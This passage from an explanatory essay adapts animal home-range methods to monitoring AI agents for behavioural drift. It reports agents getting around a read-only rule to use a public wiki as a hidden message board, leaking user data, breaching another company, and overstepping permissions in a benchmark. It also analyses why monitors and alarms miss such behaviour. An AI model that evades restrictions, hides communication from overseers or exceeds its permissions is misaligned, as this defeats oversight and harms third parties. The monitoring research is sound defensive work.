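The old area is also an estimate, and if it is a quarter too small, about 21 of 200 new actions will fall outside it even if the agent has not changed. The operator can check for this by putting the baseline period through the half-sample test from the study of 369 animals.

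### Checking 1,000 agents every day

An operator who checks 1,000 agents daily with a 1% false-alarm rate will get about 10 false alarms a day. If the checks are independent, each agent has a 97% chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year.

Checking for expansion after every new record makes false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied monitors that detect changes in the scores one AI model gives to another's work. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every score, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams of scores in one dataset and 67% in another.

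Li's alternative works like a bet against the assumption that nothing has changed. To apply it to the coverage area, the operator could start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 4.47 whenever an independent action falls outside the old area, and multiply it by 0.817 whenever one falls inside. If 5% of actions still fall outside, the average multiplier is

$$0.05\times4.47+0.95\times0.817\approx1,$$

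so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often the operator looks. With 1,000 unchanged agents, the expected number of false alarms is at most 10 in total, compared with 10 a day. If the range doubles at the start, the stake reaches 100 after about 26 independent actions.

This protection makes the alarm slower to detect later changes. After 100 uneventful independent actions, the stake would typically have shrunk to about 1/120,000. If the range doubled at that point, the alarm would take about 90 more actions to go off. Detectors that keep starting new bets avoid this delay but give a weaker guarantee. Song notes that, with the same threshold of 100, they ensure only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 observations.

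All these guarantees fail if the model of normal behavior is wrong. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors of this kind raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends publishing the number of alarms on clean data alongside any theoretical guarantee. The approach can work for agents, at least when suitable calibration data exist. *E-valuator* (2025), which checks an agent's run step by step, kept false alarms at the chosen rate on every dataset tested.

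### Baselines that absorb growth

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes a fixed reference, which compares all new data with one early period, from a moving reference, which compares each period with the one before it. A moving reference adapts to ordinary change, but it can miss slow growth altogether.

If an agent's range grows by 5% a month, about 12 of 200 independent actions will fall outside the previous month's 95% area, compared with 10 if the range had not grown. That difference is too small to trigger any reasonable alarm, and the larger range then becomes the baseline for the next month. The growth is easier to detect against the range from a year earlier, because about 38 of the 200 actions will fall outside that 95% area.

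*Q-TRACE* (2026), which is about detecting attacks on quantum encryption, uses both a fixed and a moving reference because the moving one can miss an attack that builds up slowly enough, while the fixed one eventually detects it. Song points out that a moving reference can also miss a sudden change, because the two periods being compared no longer differ once both come after the change.

If the baseline is fixed, legitimate growth will keep triggering alerts until someone updates it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for agents, updates its baseline when users mark an alert as false, then evaluates both the old and the proposed versions. This is safer than an automatic update, but a user who is tired of alerts may mark one about real growth as false, and the evaluation will reveal the mistake only if it includes a similar case.

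### Was it the model, the instructions or the work?

If the operator knows when the model, instructions or tools changed, a test for a shift can use that date and avoid the penalty for searching over possible dates. But some changes come without notice, such as when a provider updates a model. Li's monitor had the same problem, since a falling score could mean that the product had become worse or that the AI judge had become stricter. Li had the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of 200 items that people had already rated. Because the items stayed the same, a shift in their scores had to come from the judge. Rescoring detected an unannounced change of judge in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 items, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

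An operator could have an agent repeat a fixed set of tasks every week, with the same tools and instructions. If its range on those tasks grows, the model or the surrounding software has probably changed. If only its range on real work grows, the cause is more likely to be the work, the available tools or something the agent read, such as an attacker's instructions. Rerunning that work with the old instructions would show whether a new prompt was responsible.

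### Alarms already tried on agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures. Response consistency makes up 30% of the index, tool use 25%, coordination between agents 25%, and a group that includes output length, errors and human intervention 20%. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. The method flags drift when the index, computed over 50 interactions, is below 0.75 three times in a row.

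In Rath's results, the index falls from 0.94 to 0.67 over 200 interactions when nobody intervenes. But Rath simulated all 847 workflows, so the fall reflects the simulation's assumptions and is not evidence about how often real agents drift. The index also gives little weight to range. The choice of tools is one of three tool-use measures and makes up about 8% of the index. If an agent with an index of 0.94 switched to a completely different set of tools, that measure alone could lower the index only to about 0.86.

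In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested and rejected a baseline method that is the closest thing to a home-range alarm. It averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run into a single point, then used standard outlier detectors to find runs far from the normal ones. The detectors' F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad runs caught, ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. The test data had roughly equal numbers of normal and altered runs, so flagging every run would have scored about 0.65. Averaging was the main problem, because one odd step in a run of 20 moves the average by only a twentieth of that step's distance from a normal one.

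Advani's detector reads the steps in order and checks whether they suit the task. It scored 0.88 to 0.94, but did worse on runs of 11 or more steps than on short ones. This suggests a range alarm should treat each action as a separate point.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors to recognize sessions in which an attacker had altered the inputs or outputs of an agent's tools. Detectors that used only tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of each response ranked an attacked session above a normal one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the text of the arguments and responses raised this to as much as 97.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. The attacks mostly left the choice of tools unchanged, so an alarm based on types of tool would probably miss them. When only the inputs had been altered,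 one of the text-based detectors caught only 21 of 57 sessions.

These results come from test sets with far more attacks than an operator is likely to see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited 11 evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their detectors ranked attacked sessions above normal ones 88% of the time. They calculated that in 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it would raise about 203 alerts, only 15 of them correct.

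Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools the detectors had seen in training, to simulate new tools. The false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for one detector and from 4.5% to 74% for another. Such detectors would therefore work worst just after an operator adds tools, when an agent's range is most likely to grow. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the second detector's rate at or below 7%.

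False alarms are also common in other tests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that detectors of planted instructions flagged from 0% to over 90% of harmless tool outputs. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), one drift rule flagged 11 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model, but also 6 of 12 stable ones. With a second model, it flagged 16 of 18 drifting dialogues and 3 of 12 stable ones.

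### The first-contact rule

A much simpler alarm keeps a list of every host, folder and tool an agent has used and reports anything new. It needs no coordinates and can be triggered by a single action. In the reference-checking example, it would have reported all three new hosts in run 3.

The rule works well for agents with narrow jobs. An agent that handles refunds through four internal services should rarely contact a fifth, and someone can investigate each time it does. But agents that browse the web may contact new hosts in nearly every task. If 1,000 agents each make 200 contacts a day and 1.2% of those are with new hosts, the rule produces 2,400 reports a day.

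It also can't detect changes in how much an agent uses a known resource. If an agent that normally reads a customer database twice a month starts reading it 500 times a day, the new reads won't be flagged because the database is already on the list. A range alarm would probably go off, because the database would become part of the agent's 95% area. But a plain count of calls to each resource would probably reveal the change too, and it would also identify the resource responsible.

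No published study appears to have compared a home-range alarm with the first-contact rule on agent logs. Measuring the area of the range probably adds little when resources have names but no natural distances between them. Ecologists' knowledge of autocorrelation, stable ranges and baselines is more useful, and an operator can apply it to simple counts. For sensitive resources, every first contact should still go to a person. For everything else, the operator could count first contacts each week, treating a burst of related contacts as one event, and compare the count with a fixed early period. If a web-browsing agent usually reaches new hosts in three separate bursts a week and the number rises to 15, its range has probably started to grow, even if each new host looks harmless.

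## OpenAI's agents on a German wiki: an expansion that happened

In September 2026, four outside researchers reported that AI agents inside OpenAI had spent weeks writing on DSEwiki, a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names.

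*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a best guess at what happened. In this account, OpenAI had given the agents a timed task of looking things up on the web. It meant them to read websites but not write to them. The agents got around that restriction and used the wiki as a message board, leaving answers and source links for other agents. They were in internal use, not serving customers.

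### Rebuilding the record

A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives a timeline that fits the other accounts:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents make test edits on a different wiki |
| May 24 | Agents start posting on DSEwiki |
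| June 2 | A moderator notices and starts cleaning up |
| June 16–22 | Agents make about 13,000 edits |
| June 21 | Visits begin from OpenAI's own network |
| June 22 | The editing stops |
| July 1–2 | Agents make a last burst of edits on another topic |
| September 4 | The researchers publish their report |

News reports give different totals, mostly because they count different things. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) attributes 18,000 messages to DSEwiki, but SiliconANGLE gives that figure as the total for all the sites in the report. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, says "more than 15,000", which is compatible with 17,000. The reported durations also vary, from "over a month" to "roughly two months". The период from the first DSEwiki post to June 22 is about a month, or six weeks if we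 start from the test edits, and seven and a half weeks if we also include the July burst.

It is less clear when OpenAI knew. The visits on June 21 looked like a person browsing, and the researchers infer that employees found the agents and shut them down. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company learned of the problem weeks before September and kept it quiet. At the time, it was dealing with a separate breach from July, in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true if some staff noticed in June and executives heard later. TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not give a date. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on September 5 and said it had considered the incident similar to misbehavior already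 described in its research publications.

Stan (2026) stresses in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that outsiders found the posts by searching the web. The title may be an overstatement, since the moderator noticed within ten days and something apparently led OpenAI to the wiki in June.

On September 9, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described more sites, including a teacher's chemistry wiki with close to 30 agent edits. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, and that the original researchers had added 10 sites to their report. The lists overlap, so the numbers can't be added. Most of the volunteers' finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and the volunteers had not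 linked most of the sites to any company.

OpenAI's own review went further, and by September 25 the company had notified dozens of third parties (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). It also disclosed that agents had sent outside websites data from its training and testing systems, including 53 images from ChatGPT users. The company expected the investigation to take months. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of the difficulty of understanding "petabytes of agent activity logs" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*).

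Estimating a range would require those logs. The wiki's edit history is more like a camera trap's record, which shows every animal that passed one spot but not where else they went.

### A thought experiment

OpenAI's logs are not public, so the figures in this example are hypothetical, except for the 13,000 edits in the busiest week. Suppose the agents on this task make 100,000 web contacts a week, in 1,000 sessions of 100 contacts each. Sites with fewer than 500 contacts a week together receive 5% of the total, so the 95% range leaves them out. Sites that appear only once receive 1,200 of the contacts. The operator estimates a baseline from the weeks before May 24, and later posts replace some of the ordinary contacts.

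| Method | First post | 100 posts in a week | 13,000 posts in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon over sessions, with number of posts as one axis | Area rises from zero | Grows only if one session posts more | Depends on the busiest session |
| Kernel over the same sessions, 95% area | Leaves out posting | Probably leaves out posting | Includes posting |
| Occurrence distribution from a complete log | Wiki has 0.001% of use | Wiki has 0.1% | Wiki has 13% |
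| Good-Turing chance of a new site | 1.2% | 1.2% | Slightly lower |
| Share of contacts outside the baseline range | 5.0% | 5.1% | 17% |
| Step selection, with posting not on offer | Model gives it zero probability | Same | Same |

The polygon does surprisingly well if one axis counts posts. If the baseline sessions visited between 5 and 45 sites and never posted, they all lie on a line, which has no area. One session with a single post turns the line into a triangle with an area of 20, and the new corner is that session. However, an analyst who believed the agents could only read would have had no reason to count posts. With axes such as session length and number of sites, the polygon would probably have shown nothing. The 95% polygon would have discarded the posting session even if posts were counted.

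The kernel also depends on the choice of axes, and it needs a bandwidth set by hand along the posting axis because the baseline has no spread there. If 100 posts come from about 20 sessions, in line with the real average of nearly five posts per name, those sessions make up 2% of the total and stay outside the 95% area.

With a complete log, the occurrence distribution is a list of sites and their shares. The wiki is on that list from the start, but so are hundreds of other rarely used sites. The Good-Turing estimate is even less helpful. The first visit to the wiki adds one to the 1,200 sites seen once, and the second visit removes it. In the busiest week, the estimated chance of reaching a new site falls because so many contacts go to the same site.

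The share outside the baseline range gives a clear signal only in the last column. If each session carries as much information as one independent contact, this share has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so the rise to 5.1% can't be distinguished from noise. The unmistakable rise, to 17%, comes in mid-June, after the moderator had noticed on June 2. The moderator had a much easier comparison, because 100 posts are a tenth of a percent of the agents' contacts but five times the number of edits the wiki had received in ten years.

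Step selection is the only method that flags every post, because its list of available actions is also a list of permitted actions. This assumes that the log distinguishes posts from ordinary visits. A first-contact rule would also need that distinction. If it listed only sites, it would report the wiki once, along with many other new sites.

Now suppose the busiest week repeats and the operator uses it as the new baseline. The wiki would fall inside the 95% range, and the share of contacts outside that range would return to 5%. A habit that OpenAI had never wanted would count as normal use of the home range. The next alarm would come when someone shut the agents down. The overlap is 0.93 between a week with 13% of contacts on the wiki and an otherwise identical week with none, whether the agents are starting to post or stopping.

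### Thousands of short visits

If each name belonged to one agent, the average agent posted on DSEwiki fewer than five times. The names don't reliably identify individual agents, since an agent can use several or share one. But many agents probably each made a small excursion while their joint range grew a lot.

Suppose 1,000 agents each make 200 web contacts, two of them posts to an outside site. About 12 of each agent's contacts then fall outside the 95% range, compared with the usual 10. The standard deviation is at least 3, so the two extra contacts don't make any single agent look unusual. Together, the agents have about 11,900 contacts outside the range instead of 10,000. Even if each agent's 200 contacts carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the excess is about six standard deviations. The margin would be smaller if ordinary behavior was correlated between agents,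 as it probably is when they share a task.

Pooling too many agents also hides the growth. If the operator combined these agents with others making 100 million contacts a week, the busiest week's 13,000 posts would be 0.013% of the total. The best unit is probably the group of agents working on the same task. The wiki's owner also had to choose how to group the activity. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, although the posts seemed to come from thousands of visitors when sorted by name.

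Unlike most animals in tracking studies, these agents could also use answers left by earlier agents, so the wiki became part of the group's working area even though each session was short. It served much the same purpose as the diaries that the island agents kept between resets, except that it was shared and on a stranger's website. Willison raises the possibility that training had built knowledge of the wiki into the model, in which case the model would be a better unit of analysis than the task group. OpenAI has not published enough to settle this.

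### Usual and permitted

An agent can also regularly overstep its permissions without leaving its own company's systems. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how often this happens when nobody is attacking the agent. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email that the agent could write from the contact record it was given, but the agent also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox.

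They describe an agent's permissions as a boundary $B=(D,T,S,H)$, which covers the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may continue. Authorization drift occurs in a run with actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(a_i,B)>0,$$

where $\varphi$ is 1 for an action outside the boundary and 0 otherwise. One forbidden action is enough, whereas a 95% range can ignore one action in twenty.

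The benchmark has 648 samples in seven areas of work, such as finance and security. Each has a permitted way to finish the task and a tempting shortcut that is not permitted. A program checks tool calls against a list of violations, and an AI model judges whether the agent finished the task. These are the results for 13 models with ordinary tool calling:

| Model | Finished the task | Crossed a boundary | Finished without crossing |
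|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.7% | 54.7% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.1% | 46.5% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 82.9% | 32.3% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.3% | 25.0% | 62.3% |
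| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 12.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that finished the most tasks also crossed boundaries the most. They usually didn't have to, since at least one model finished without a violation on 86% of the tasks analyzed. But these rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues kept a sample only if at least two of eight trial runs, by two of the models, took a shortcut. One of those two models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its position at the top may partly reflect how they chose the samples. A human check of 20 samples found that the permitted route was workable in only 70%.

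For every model, the most common violation was collecting data beyond what the task allowed, typically early or in the middle of a run. Cao and colleagues think this fits an agent gathering extra context to be helpful, though their data don't establish the cause.

The violations were also habitual. For the three models that crossed boundaries most often, a task that led to a violation in one run did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. If an agent searches the manager's mailbox nearly every time it writes a follow-up email, a range estimated from its past runs will probably include the mailbox. An alarm for range expansion would then miss the violation, and might go off if the agent stopped searching the mailbox.

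A range estimate measures what is usual, not what is permitted, so it can't replace a list of permissions. Posting on DSEwiki was unusual at first and had become usual by late June, but it was forbidden the whole time. A permission check needs no baseline, so it would give the same result for the first post and the ten-thousandth.

Less activity doesn't necessarily mean better compliance either. When Cao and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in software that plans before acting, violations fell from 61% of runs to 8%. But among the runs without a violation, the share that finished the task fell from 94% to 23%. The benchmark also covers only single agents in single sessions, so it doesn't test the kind of shared memory that the wiki provided.

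Permission lists can miss misuse too, especially when they name places and not purposes. In September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one, agents used an internal software repository as a message board. If the agents already had permission to store files there, neither a list of allowed sites nor a first-contact rule would have flagged this use.

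Range methods can help when an agent performs a permitted action unusually often. Nolan reports that agents, probably from the same group as those on the wiki, requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. OpenAI had allowed them to read the web, so checking those requests against a list of permissions might not have flagged them, but comparing the number of visits with an earlier period would have.
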